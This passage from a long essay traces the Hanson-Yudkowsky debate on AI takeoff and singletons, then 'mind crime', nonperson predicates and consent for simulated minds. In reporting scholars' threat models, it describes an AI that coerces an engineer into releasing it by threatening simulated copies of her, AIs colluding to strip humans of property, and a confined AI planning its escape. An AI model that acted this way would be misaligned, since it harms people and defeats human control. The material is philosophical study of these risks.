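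Yudkowsky added that a foom lasting two years would still support his conclusion. If capability improved by only two to six orders of magnitude in that time, it would double every 5 to 16 weeks, no faster than the whole economy in Hanson's forecast. Much of the argument about speed is therefore about secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

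Hanson's figures raise a similar problem. He thought the first project to emulate a brain could hardly be much more than a year ahead, but a project that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. His scenario avoids this problem because the monthly doubling is the growth rate of an economy of many firms. A lone project whose first emulations cost more than human workers would grow much more slowly.

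Shulman doubted that the leading project would behave like an ordinary firm. He argued that a government that developed brain emulation first could emulate a few loyal experts, make millions of copies, and regularly restore them from saved versions to keep their loyalty from drifting. That would produce a singleton without any AI that rewrites itself. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that a project seeking profit would choose sane people with high earning power to emulate. But he later conceded that a group that suddenly made the last breakthrough needed for emulation, when computers were already cheap, could gain enormous wealth and use it however it chose.

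### Whether people would keep their property

nigerweiss's argument needs rich people to survive into the multipolar future, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would even if no project pulled ahead. If AIs as a group left humans behind, he argued, they would gain by writing the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the legal system. Selfish humans find such plots hard to organize because they can't watch all their partners at once, but AIs could inspect one another's code.

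Hanson expected AIs to rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He thought a group could not easily strip humans of their property without damaging the institution that protected its own. He doubted that a legal system would be enforced if it gave most of the world's income to a few ancient owners, but he thought modest claims to land or sunlight probably would be, and that in such a rich world even a tiny share would be plenty to live on.

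Hanson's reply is reasonable while AIs are unsure of one another. It is weaker if they can agree on a rule that singles out biological humans, since human societies have often kept one group's property secure while taking another's. Some humans could still afford to run simulations if Hanson is right, but only AIs could if Yudkowsky is right, and no one has a good estimate of how many AIs would want to.

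### Whether anyone should want a singleton

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned against treating AI as a race for control of the world. In a total war, each side believes the other will accept nothing less than total victory, so it refuses to cooperate and tolerates little dissent at home. This belief can be self-fulfilling, because if enough people expect their rivals to use a technology to seize power, they have to try to seize it first. He thought it far better for firms to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another.

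Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, no one can dominate, even if everyone hoards their discoveries. If it is steeper, a leader will dominate by hoarding but not by sharing, and Hanson's warning applies. But if there are cliffs, one more discovery can give its owner the option of taking over, however much the parties shared before. He put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third. At such a cliff, an AI indifferent to people would choose between getting perhaps 10 units of whatever it values by trading and 1,000 by taking everything. Hanson said that such a large exception to the history of technology required a very good argument, and he hadn't seen one yet.

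The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky distinguished having power from using it. He called a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give one party the *option* of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense, whether or not that party would hurt anybody. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent, because its inhabitants would spend much of their wealth on defence and use up the rest in the race to the stars that Hanson had described. He asked what Hanson would do if the future turned out to be winner-take-all.

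Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war he would fight, and that on Yudkowsky's assumptions he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. He also agreed it wasn't obvious that we should reject a singleton if we could choose the kind, but he objected to the conflict needed to create one. Announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded to him like declaring war on everybody else. Yudkowsky answered that he had yet to stab anyone, and that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket.

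The quarrel grew sharper in *Two Visions Of Heritage*. Hanson described his own future as continuing a long inheritance, in which cells, minds and economies pass on accumulated innovations while values keep changing. He described Yudkowsky's as a saga in which a few geniuses build "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky rejected the description and asked what would be good about Hanson's future if almost nobody in it valued what we value. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He gave ems' mild attitude to death as an example of a change that didn't seem terrible to him.

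The objection to simulating people without their consent is another value that could change. If competition shapes values, as Hanson believes, our descendants will keep this one only if it puts them at little disadvantage. Yudkowsky wanted to stop values from drifting instead, but the result would be only as good as the values preserved. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said that the default result of a foom is an AI built by people with shallow insights, and that the AI's values shift haphazardly as it rewrites itself and then freeze forever. The ban he had forecast in 2001 would therefore come only if the builders managed something he now called extraordinarily difficult.

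Yudkowsky's own idea of a good outcome was a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears when nobody needs it. As in 2004, he ruled out programming his own preference into the AI. *Not Taking Over the World* asks what Hanson would do with unlimited power, since doing nothing would leave the sick and dying without help. Hanson compared such power to a magic ring on a pedestal. He said he would grab it if he expected to do better than whoever would otherwise take it, then think very carefully and ask for advice. He answered "no sudden moves" when Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give the economist Tyler Cowen in the same position.

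In that post, Yudkowsky gives the example of a man called Fred who spends all day giving himself electric shocks. An ordinary legislator can say that a law protecting everyone's freedom must protect Fred's too, but somebody with unlimited and perfectly precise power can't, because they could protect everyone's freedom except Fred's. For the same reason, a singleton with that much control could not excuse a private torture chamber as an unavoidable consequence of allowing private computing.

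### Captive minds on private computers

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky argued that any future that successfully prohibits slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their own computing power. His example was a larger version of the hell polis of 2001, with a septillion (10²⁴) captive minds on a star-powered computer owned by the mental descendant of a serial killer.

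He allowed that something other than a singleton could prevent this. He wrote that a satisfactory future needs "certain stable global properties" and that a singleton is one way to get them. If no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would have uploads set up a constitutional operating system, ultimately controlled by majority vote or something similar. His position is more careful than the one nigerweiss later attributed to him, because it requires the rule to hold everywhere but leaves open who enforces it.

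In his replies to that post, as printed in the book, Hanson discusses war and the meaning of words but not the captives. He came closest to the subject in November, when readers asked whether ems would be slaves. He quoted an earlier article in which he had written that laws might ban such workers or allow only those born with enough wealth for a life of leisure. (Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space had been a rule of the second kind.) But without "global and draconian enforcement", Hanson argued, profits would soon create a sprawling black market. Huge numbers of cheap workers would exist, and only their legal status would be in doubt.

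Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that a ban on running certain minds would fail wherever enforcement was patchy. But Hanson's black market is driven by profit. A world could tolerate a thriving trade in cheap labour and still hunt down torturers, if its people cared enough and could find them.

To deal with dangerous AI, Hanson proposed in *Wrapping Up* that developers show they can pay for any harm their creations do, as he would require of people who raise pit bulls. Their insurers would then insist on tests. This would protect other people, but it wouldn't protect a mind held captive in the developer's own computer unless the law let someone claim damages on its behalf.

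The first victims might be emulations damaged in engineering tests, before anyone simulated people for fun. Hanson expected emulation projects to try many shortcuts to cut costs, checking each time that the emulation "stayed sane", and presumably it sometimes wouldn't. Yudkowsky complained that an economist should at least mention it when a company's plan involves torture and murder. The person whose brain was scanned might have agreed to the project, but a copy that woke up as a botched emulation could reasonably say it had not agreed to that.

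### What they left open

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The 2013 book includes a transcript, a summary and analysis of the whole dispute by Kaj Sotala, and a new technical report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The report's central quantity is the return on reinvested cognitive work, which is how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it spends its thinking on improving minds.

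To see why this matters, suppose a project's capability *C* starts at 1 and grows at the rate d*C*/d*t* = *C*ᵏ, where *k* measures the returns. Suppose also that one project starts half a unit of time before an identical rival.

- If *k* is 1/2, the leader has a capability of 36 after ten units and the rival about 33. The lead is worth 9% and shrinking.
- If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, and the leader stays about 1.65 times as capable as its rival.
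- If *k* is 2, which is the case of the computers that do chip research, the leader's capability is 1/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.99 it has reached 100, while the rival has barely reached 2.

Hanson's experience of economies suggests that *k* is near 1, with many loops and obstacles cancelling out. Yudkowsky's foom requires *k* to stay above 1 for long enough to matter. Neither had a measurement for a machine that improves its own design, because nobody had built one that did it well. The formula also leaves out leaks between projects, so a high *k* alone would not settle whether one project would overtake the others.

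Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on what would count as evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that thousands of economists had tested over decades of studying growth. Yudkowsky replied that all of this experience concerned human beings, whereas his argument was about what happens when someone modifies the mind itself. They discussed using a referee, and Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and economic growth, but the published exchange contains no verdict from Jones.

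Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky might be talking about different periods. Hanson claimed that no group would dominate after ems arrived, and Yudkowsky claimed that one would after an intelligence explosion. If enough time separates the two events, both could be right. Miller thought a long gap likely, but Shulman had already asked Hanson why a million sped-up copies of a great mathematician couldn't write a superhuman AI within a month.

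## Which simulations contain a person, and what consent could mean, since 2008

In December 2008, as his debate with Hanson was ending, Yudkowsky returned in *Nonperson Predicates* to a problem he had left open in 2004: an AI may create people while predicting them. He compares predicting people with predicting the planets' motion. Early astronomers modelled the planets with cycles upon cycles. Later astronomers calculated a simplified Uranus's position moment by moment, accurately enough to infer Neptune from the errors.

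An AI surrounded by people would look for good models of what they do and say, including what they say about being conscious. The best model of a particular woman might contain so much of her thinking that it claims to be conscious for much the same reason she does. That model would be a person, though not necessarily the same person as her.

Finding a good model usually means trying many and discarding the ones that predict wrongly. If the models are people, discarding them kills them. Suppose a singleton predicts each of eight billion people once a day and tries a hundred models of each. If only one model in a million is detailed enough to be conscious, the singleton creates 800,000 people a day and deletes nearly all of them. These figures are invented, but nigerweiss's rich hobbyists would have trouble creating and deleting that many people.

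Yudkowsky questioned the hope that an AI capable of creating a person in a simulation would also be clever enough to avoid doing so. A human mind may not be the simplest kind that can be conscious, so an immature AI could create a person by accident while trying to understand its own programmers. He also saw no guarantee that a model is unconscious because it leaves some details vague, since the remaining parts still interact.

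### A test that may err in one direction only

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a function that must return 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A computation that gets a 0 is therefore not a person, but one that gets a 1 may or may not be. The AI may run only the models that get a 0.

He asked for a one-sided test because one of the two possible errors is much worse than the other. If the test returns 1 for a model that isn't a person, the AI has to use a cruder model and may predict somebody's behaviour less well. If it returns 0 for a person, the AI creates a captive, and repeats the mistake every time it uses a model of that kind. A one-sided test also requires less philosophy, because its designers need to know enough about consciousness to recognize some things that lack it, but don't have to settle every doubtful case.

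A test that always returned 1 would be safe but useless, because the AI could run nothing. Yudkowsky hoped for a set of tests, with a quick one to clear most models and more specialized ones for models of people. A 0 from any test would be enough to clear a model. Adding tests lets the AI run more models, but it also creates more chances to clear a person by mistake. If each of ten tests wrongly clears one person in a million, together they could clear as many as ten in a million. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that no test in the set ever make this mistake. He admitted that he had no such test, apart from trivial ones.

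One commenter (apparently Hanson, judging by a later reply) asked why the programmers had to solve this problem instead of leaving it to the AI. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious. A singleton bound by a rule against simulating people without their consent faces the same problem. It can't obey the rule until it can tell which of its own computations are people, and the research needed to find out may break the rule.

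Yudkowsky developed this argument in *Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics. If we asked an AI what we would conclude about personhood given a thousand years to think, the obvious way for it to answer would be to simulate us thinking.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), objected in the comments that even a rough understanding of human wishes would help a great deal. An AI doesn't need a thousand years of simulated philosophy to realize that Yudkowsky would dislike being simulated for a thousand years. It could avoid the obvious cases and ask a human about the doubtful ones. Christiano added that an AI able to overpower humanity but unable to reason this well about our wishes would be catastrophic for other reasons.

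Yudkowsky replied that an AI could have a large collection of his remarks about consciousness and still not know how to apply them to a computer program. He also expected a rough definition that covers most conscious programs, but not all, to fail when an AI looks for the most accurate permitted model of a human. The AI would search among the programs that don't meet the definition, and the most accurate of those may well still be a person.

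Christiano seems right about the flagrant cases. Yudkowsky shows in his reply that the remaining errors might not be rare, because the AI's search for accuracy would lead it towards them. But he assumes that the AI treats the definition as an obstacle, whereas Christiano had in mind an AI that wants to avoid harming simulated people and would be as wary of a loophole as we would.

Even a list of approved kinds of program may not be safe. A simulation of gravity with enough orbiting bodies could in principle act as a computer, and that computer could run a person. A test for whether a program contains a person must also avoid creating one. If the test runs the program and asks whether it feels conscious, an honest "yes" would mean the test had already simulated a person.

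### Mind crime

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named the danger "mind crime", meaning harm done to conscious minds that exist inside a computer's processes. In Bostrom's example, an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists two further motives, blackmail and "creating indexical uncertainty", which means making people unsure which of several individuals they are.

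Suppose an AI wants an engineer to release it. It runs a thousand copies of her, each apparently sitting in her office, and announces that it will torture any copy that refuses. If she applies Bostrom's indifference principle, she should be 99.9% confident that she is a copy. The AI then has a reason to create people who will suffer, even if it has no interest in history or fun.

The Arbital article adds sources of mind crime that don't involve modelling humans. An AI might simulate alien civilizations in detail while estimating whether they exist. One of its components, perhaps the part that allocates memory, might turn out to work best as a self-aware agent. Or the AI might run conscious versions of its possible future selves while deciding how to rewrite itself, and delete the ones it rejects.

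People disagree about how much mind crime matters compared with other AI failures. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), ranks it below the failures that destroy humanity, but says that torturing or deleting simulated beings could be as bad as a moral catastrophe in the real world. A participant in the reading group argued that an AI which did this only until it matured and saw its mistake would still be a qualified success, because the benefits would far outweigh the harm. One of Arbital's research proposals is similar: to ignore the problem until humanity spreads to the stars. Another proposal is to store the modelled people instead of deleting them and make sure they are happy, which would avoid killing them but would still mean simulating them without their consent.

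Accepting mind crime for a while may be defensible if the alternative is extinction. But the singleton would then have created more people without their consent than any private owner it was meant to restrain. The case for a singleton as the protector of simulated people therefore depends on how it thinks as well as which laws it enforces.

### An AI that is not a person

Yudkowsky also wanted a nonperson predicate so that programmers could check that the AI itself was not a person. He gave his main reason in *Can't Unbirth a Child* on 28 December 2008. Programmers can rewrite a program that feels nothing as often as they like, and can make it conscious later if they decide they should, but once they have created a person, they can't undo it without killing somebody.

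Yudkowsky's example is a lonely AI that creates trillions of other conscious AIs. They are peaceful, support themselves and can be happy, but they care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. Then they ask for the vote. If humans grant it, most of the galaxy becomes cheesecake, but refusing would mean that a tiny minority rules over trillions of people who have done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky found no good solution and advised against creating such AIs.

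He also worried that a conscious superintelligence might be so large that its interests outweighed those of all humanity, and that its builders would have fixed its character before they understood what they were doing. He concluded that the first superintelligence should not be conscious, and that decisions about new kinds of people could wait until it, or some other process, was wise enough to make them.

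Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that the usual methods of making an AI safe, which include confining it, watching it and altering its goals, are likely to be serious wrongs if the AI has moral interests. So if the future singleton is a person, its builders may have to mistreat one person to protect the rest. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying such systems until somebody has resolved the problem, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

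### How far the tests have come

Nobody has produced the nonperson predicate Yudkowsky asked for. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. They note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. They favour theories that explain why we talk about consciousness, such as global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when many parts of the mind can use it. A nonperson predicate built on one such theory would be only as reliable as the theory.

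The best-known practical method is a checklist. In 2023, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues drew fourteen indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and looked for them in AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. A nonperson predicate has to guarantee that a system isn't conscious, and a checklist like this can only make consciousness seem more or less likely.

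Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a "non-negligible" chance that it has interests of its own. Like Yudkowsky's test, this criterion counts doubt in the system's favour, but it doesn't specify which chances are negligible. A one-in-a-million chance sounds negligible for a single program, but if an AI runs 800 billion such programs a day, the expected number of victims is 800,000 a day.

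They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2080 about a human brain emulation called Emma. By then, there is strong scientific evidence that a perfect emulation would be conscious. But Emma begins as an average of thousands of people's brain scans, and it is unclear whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her thoughts resemble a dream or a psychosis, and she needs about another million before she can think coherently. So even in this story, the evidence about consciousness applies better to the finished emulation than to the damaged versions made along the way.

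Bostrom and Shulman suggest that consciousness comes in degrees, varying in scope and intensity from a drowsy mouse's to a fully alert human's. A test with two answers has to draw a line somewhere on that scale, and the one-sided design only ensures that the line is low.

### Four substitutes for consent

Suppose that somebody does find a reliable test. A ruler who enforces a ban must still decide what counts as consent, and nobody can agree in advance to being created, because until then there is nobody to ask. Four things might stand in for that agreement:

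| Simulated person | Consent of the original | Hypothetical consent | Approval afterwards | A right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a living person | The creator can ask | The original's views are good evidence | Possible within minutes | Workable, if the copy has somewhere to go |
| Reconstruction of a dead person | Only if the person left instructions | A guess from letters and records | Possible, if the person learns the truth | Requires telling the person |
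| Invented person | There is no original | Depends on the design | The designer can build it in | The designer can remove the wish to use it |
| Everyone in a simulated history | Nearly all the originals are dead | Some would agree and others would not | Many die too young to give it | Using it changes the history |

The original's consent looks strongest when the simulation is a copy of a living person, because the copy wakes up remembering that she agreed. Whether she did agree depends on whether she is the same person as the original. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) treats this as a separate question from whether an upload is conscious. Agreeing to be copied resembles agreeing to an operation if the copy is the same person, but if she is someone new, the original has consented on someone else's behalf.

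Bostrom and Shulman think a person can survive as an emulation. But when the original also survives, she goes home while the copy goes to work in the computer. Even if she thought carefully about the copy's life, she may have accepted risks for it that she wouldn't have accepted for herself. Emma's case is worse because she isn't any of the thousands of volunteers who eagerly agreed to have their brains scanned, so their agreement doesn't amount to her consent.

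Hypothetical consent is the consent someone would give if we could ask them. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient. It works tolerably well for a copy of a living person, and for a dead person who left clear opinions. A historian who wants to reconstruct a medieval peasant has far less evidence of what the peasant would say, and has a stake in the answer. The creator of an invented person chooses that person's character, and so influences whether the person would consent.

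A creator who waits and asks people whether they approve doesn't have to guess. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, points out that most people are glad to have existed, and that people in an ancestor simulation would feel the same about their lives as we do about ours. But if 99% of the roughly 100 billion people in a complete simulated history approved, a billion would not, and the others' approval would not answer their objection. Many more would have died as infants, without forming an opinion.

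A right to leave requires that the people inside know they are in a simulation, can make a decision, and have somewhere to go, but it doesn't require the creator to predict or average anybody's wishes. People in a faithful re-run of the Middle Ages wouldn't know they were in a simulation, and telling them would make the re-run unfaithful. The creator could instead wake each person at the moment of simulated death and offer a life outside. That would be very kind, but they would already have lived through horrors such as the plague.

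Some people can't use such a right even when they know about it. In a discussion of the utopian story *everything is okay*, one reader raised the case of minds that alter themselves into insanity and suffer terribly. The reader thought consent made little sense for them, and suggested that people choose in advance whom they trust. A copied person could do this before the scan, but an invented person has no earlier life in which to do it.

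A right to stop being simulated would be easier to provide than a right to leave the simulation, because leaving requires somewhere else to go. But a mind that exists only in the simulation would die if it stopped being simulated, and a person who dislikes a simulation may not want to die to escape it.

### Whether birth is any different

If creating people without their consent is wrong, every parent has done something wrong. Bostrom's remark that it isn't clear why making another human race would be immoral rested on this argument. Dainton goes further and asks whether it might be immoral *not* to run ancestor simulations if we could, since their inhabitants would be glad to be alive.

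Dainton takes most seriously the objection that the inhabitants of such simulations are deceived about their world. Anyone who runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people for thousands of years of their time. But he thinks future simulators might still decide that the benefit of existing outweighs the deception. He worries much less about people who deceive only themselves, for instance by taking a two-day break in an imaginary nineteenth century.

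Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, from the ethics of procreation, supports Dainton. If a person's life is worth living, and the only alternative was that they would never exist, it is hard to say that creating them made them worse off. But in Gregory Kavka's 1982 example, a couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child may find life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, yet almost everyone thinks the couple has done wrong. An owner who creates a captive to populate a private world is doing much the same.

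Seana Shiffrin, in a 1999 article on wrongful life, explains why a person's later gratitude may not justify creating them without consent. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save him from a greater harm. But a rich man may not drop gold bars from a plane onto strangers, even if someone whose arm he breaks ends up far better off and glad of the gold. Shiffrin argues that we may presume consent to a harm that prevents a worse one, but not to a harm that only brings a benefit. Creating somebody is like dropping the gold, because a person who is never created suffers nothing.

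Shiffrin thinks having children is never entirely innocent, though she does not conclude that it is always wrong. She thinks parents owe their children something for it, much as Yudkowsky's Sysop would have made creators endow new citizens. She also argues that presumed consent is especially doubtful for birth, because the harms of life can be severe, nobody can escape them easily, and nobody can base the presumption on the character of a child who doesn't exist yet.

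Simulation could do better than birth on the last two points, because the creator of a copy knows the character of the person copied, and a well-run simulation could have a painless exit. Nearly everyone in a faithful ancestor simulation would have neither advantage. The creator of a simulation also has more control than parents do. Parents can't make a child safe from all disease, but someone who re-runs the fourteenth century faithfully chooses to include the Black Death.

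The comparison with birth shows that the lack of prior consent can't be the whole complaint, unless we also condemn parents. A ruler could ban creating any mind without its prior agreement, which would forbid every new digital person, however happy. Or the ruler could ban only holding a mind that wants to leave, which parents don't normally claim the right to do to their grown children. The narrower ban is better justified and would still stop most of what nigerweiss feared.

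A hobbyist who wanted a Renaissance court would have a legal alternative. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that prosperous digital actors could play characters who suffer, as human actors do, provided that an actor's method doesn't create an inner model of the character that really suffers, which would be mind crime.

### Minds designed to agree

Even a ban on keeping people against their will has a weakness when their creator can decide what they will want. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) imagines a future in which a superintelligence gives each human a separate utopia, which a personal AI arranges according to what that human would want on reflection. In the discussion, Thomas Cederborg supposes that every mind created there must enthusiastically consent to its creation, that nobody may torture it, and that both rules are perfectly enforced. He then describes how a personal AI could obey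 both rules and still do something dreadful.

Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's AI therefore looks for a mind that would satisfy the rules and whose suffering would horrify Steve. It finds OldSteve, Cederborg's name for the man Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve has come to believe that he had a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He suffers horribly, but his own mind causes the suffering, so nobody is torturing him. Bob's AI can make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a long time.

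Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the personal AIs were much more powerful than the ones checking for aggression. Cederborg answered that their relative power didn't matter, since he had assumed that the rules were enforced perfectly and OldSteve didn't break them. Roko also suggested preventing Bob's AI from knowing that Steve exists, but conceded that it could then invent somebody similar and mistreat them instead.

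Roko thought the difficulty would be common, and not only among people like Bob. He expected most humans, given the resources, to want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top. His example is a man who fills a volcano lair with adoring companions. They consent to being there, though a world arranged for their benefit would look very different. Roko was reluctant to forbid this because the companions would lose an existence they would have enjoyed. His argument wrongly assumes that people lose something by never being created.

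He concluded that no boundary is neat and that the best available one is informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of a mind's existence is miserable. He also mentioned a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which every child in a world of separate communities learns about the other communities and how to leave their own. This would help a mind that somebody had kept ignorant, but OldSteve could fully understand what he was taught and still stay.

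Cederborg preferred to deal with the problem earlier, by giving people influence over whether any powerful AI adopts goals that concern them. This might protect Steve, but it is less clear how it could help OldSteve, who doesn't exist when Bob's AI adopts the goal of making him.

Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly if someone has engineered the consent. The same is true when one unusually compliant individual copies itself to meet a demand for compliance, which Hanson expects lenders and employers to encourage. Bostrom and Shulman say creators should make minds likely to approve of their own creation, but should also avoid making any mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

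The second requirement would rule out OldSteve, whose misery is part of his design, but not the companions in the volcano lair, who may be perfectly happy. Whether their creator has wronged them depends on whether someone can have a valid complaint about the wishes they were given, even if they are very unlikely to make it.

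## Which powers would ban such simulations, and whether a ban needs a singleton

A rule about consent protects simulated people only if some power wants the rule and can enforce it. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) gives a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he puts the chance that humans enforce a universal ban at about 5%. He thinks people are far more likely to run thousands of such simulations, on purpose (60%) or without believing that anyone inside is conscious (40%). Both could happen, and he gives a 25% chance that neither does, which implies a 15% chance that only the second happens.

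These are one person's guesses, and they concern simulations of at least tens of thousands of minds. A ban that also had to stop a hobbyist from holding one simulated person captive would be even harder to enforce.

### What each kind of ruler would want

A superintelligence that became a singleton could prevent almost any bad outcome, according to Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, but one with the wrong goals could itself cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Other kinds of singleton vary in the same way:

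| Ruler | Would it want the ban? | What it could gain by breaking it | Who could hold it to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI aligned with humanity's considered wishes | If people would want it on reflection | Better forecasts, trial runs of possible futures | Nobody, once it is in charge |
| Misaligned AI | Only if the ban served some other goal | Knowledge, bargaining power | Nobody |
| Dictator | For everybody else | Amusement, threats, obedient followers | Perhaps the dictator's own officials |
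| World democracy | If enough voters care | Entertainment, cheap labour | Courts, opposition parties, voters |
| Minimal enforcer of security | Only where a simulation threatens security | Forecasts of threats | Its designers, before they start it |

An aligned AI looks like the safest of these rulers, but it would also have reasons to simulate people. Saad suggests that we could simulate possible long-term futures to look for drawbacks before committing to one. That is prudent, but a simulation accurate enough to show that a future would make its inhabitants miserable may itself contain people who are miserable. The AI might also have taken its values from someone who was otherwise decent but indifferent to simulated minds.

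Caring about everybody's welfare might not be enough either. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that wanted to maximize total happiness and took this literally would count a day spent designing painless workers as a loss of 8.6 × 10¹⁸ potential lives, so it might immediately build and send out workers that can suffer.

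A dictator has good reason to ban simulations by everyone else. Someone who stole a scan of the dictator's brain could question a million copies of it for state secrets, and a private computer could house a simulated army. But nothing would force the dictator to obey the ban. Saad points out that malevolent people today can create few new victims, can't make anyone suffer more than a human body allows, and usually have to hide what they do. Conscious simulations would remove the first two limits, and a dictator who had beaten every rival would not need to hide.

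Even a tyrant who is not a sadist might be tempted to run such simulations. Sotala and Gloor note that the Romans watched gladiators fight for entertainment, and that many people today want criminals to suffer severely. A tyrant whose subjects were digital would be very hard to remove. Holden Karnofsky's blog post on how conscious software would change society, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, describes a ruler who programs the citizens' virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever somebody else is about to take power.

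Saad mentions an odd way to deter even a ruler like that, which is to simulate many would-be tyrants and punish those who act on their impulses. A real tyrant would then worry about being one of the simulated ones. This would mean creating people without their consent to punish them, and it would deter only tyrants who took the simulation argument seriously.

A world democracy would have a selfish reason to control who creates minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. But this reason would not apply to captives in a private computer, who never get to vote, or to any digital minds if the democracy denied them all the vote.

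Voters might also enjoy what a ban would forbid. Players of today's computer games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game. If future opponents were conscious, most voters could be customers. Sotala and Gloor compare this to factory farming, and report a more hopeful view from a writer called West, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". West thinks people farm animals cruelly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. If West is right, voters would accept a ban once game characters that feel nothing were cheap and convincing enough. They would probably be cheap, because a character that only has to act convincingly may need much less computation than a whole mind.

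Bostrom's nearly invisible enforcer provides security and little else, so protecting simulated captives is not among its duties. But in a world where a private computer can hide a dangerous AI, it could hardly provide security without inspecting private computers, where it would find captives and leave them. Enforcing a ban as well would require few new capabilities, so whether it protected simulated people would depend almost entirely on whether its designers had thought to include them.

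### Whether an AI that exterminated us would simulate people

In his 2001 forecast, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody would simulate people after an extermination. Several authors have since given reasons why the surviving AI might do so.

Many of these reasons apply mainly before a takeover, while the AI still has to predict what people will do. Saad says rerunning history in simulation could improve an AI's forecasts of human behaviour, and that an AI confined to a test environment might simulate ways of escaping. Once everyone outside was dead, the AI would have little use for either kind of simulation.

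A singleton might still want to know about other civilizations. Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever stops dead matter from turning into a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI could re-run the evolution of life on Earth to work out where the filter lies, and so whether it should expect to meet other civilizations. That would repeat the suffering of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, and of people too if the simulation ran long enough. The Arbital entry *distant SIs* (superintelligences) advises against building an AI that thinks about alien civilizations at all, partly because of the risk of mind crime.

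The AI might also want to bargain. A threat to torture simulated humans works only on somebody who cares about them, and after an extermination, anyone who did would have to be far away. Bostrom takes the possibility of distant powers seriously in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. His "cosmic host" is whatever set of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, perhaps galactic civilizations or the owners of a computer that is simulating us. If an AI believed in such a host, it might simulate civilizations to find out what their descendants tend to want, or create victims to extort something from the host. This is very speculative, since the AI would need some way to communicate a threat or have the host infer it.

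The case that an AI in control wouldn't run conscious simulations on a large scale is less developed. Saad gives a 15% chance that, with conscious simulations feasible, humans lose control to AIs that choose not to run them on a large scale. He doesn't say how likely he thinks we are to lose control, so we can't work out from this figure how likely he thinks an AI that had taken over would be to make that choice. An AI might not need such simulations, because good forecasts rarely require copying everything. A meteorologist doesn't track each molecule, and an AI with our libraries and a few preserved brains might learn all it wanted to know about us from models too crude to be conscious. Sotala and Gloor also allow that suffering may require something quite specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, in which case an AI would be less likely to create it by accident.

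The computing power needed to re-run human history would not much deter an AI with planet-sized computers, so it would have little reason not to do so if it saw the slightest use in it. Some AIs that exterminated their makers would probably simulate people and others wouldn't. That undermines Yudkowsky's claim as an answer to the simulation argument, because a few exceptions can defeat the claim.

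Such an AI might also create minds that suffer without simulating anybody. Sotala and Gloor observe that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI that needed workers might build them to feel it. The workers might feel little else. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific responses, whereas joy encourages open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would often need specific responses from its workers and might not want them to form friendships.

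### Finding a captive in a private computer

Protecting simulated people requires knowing what private computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers, and they suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse at home.

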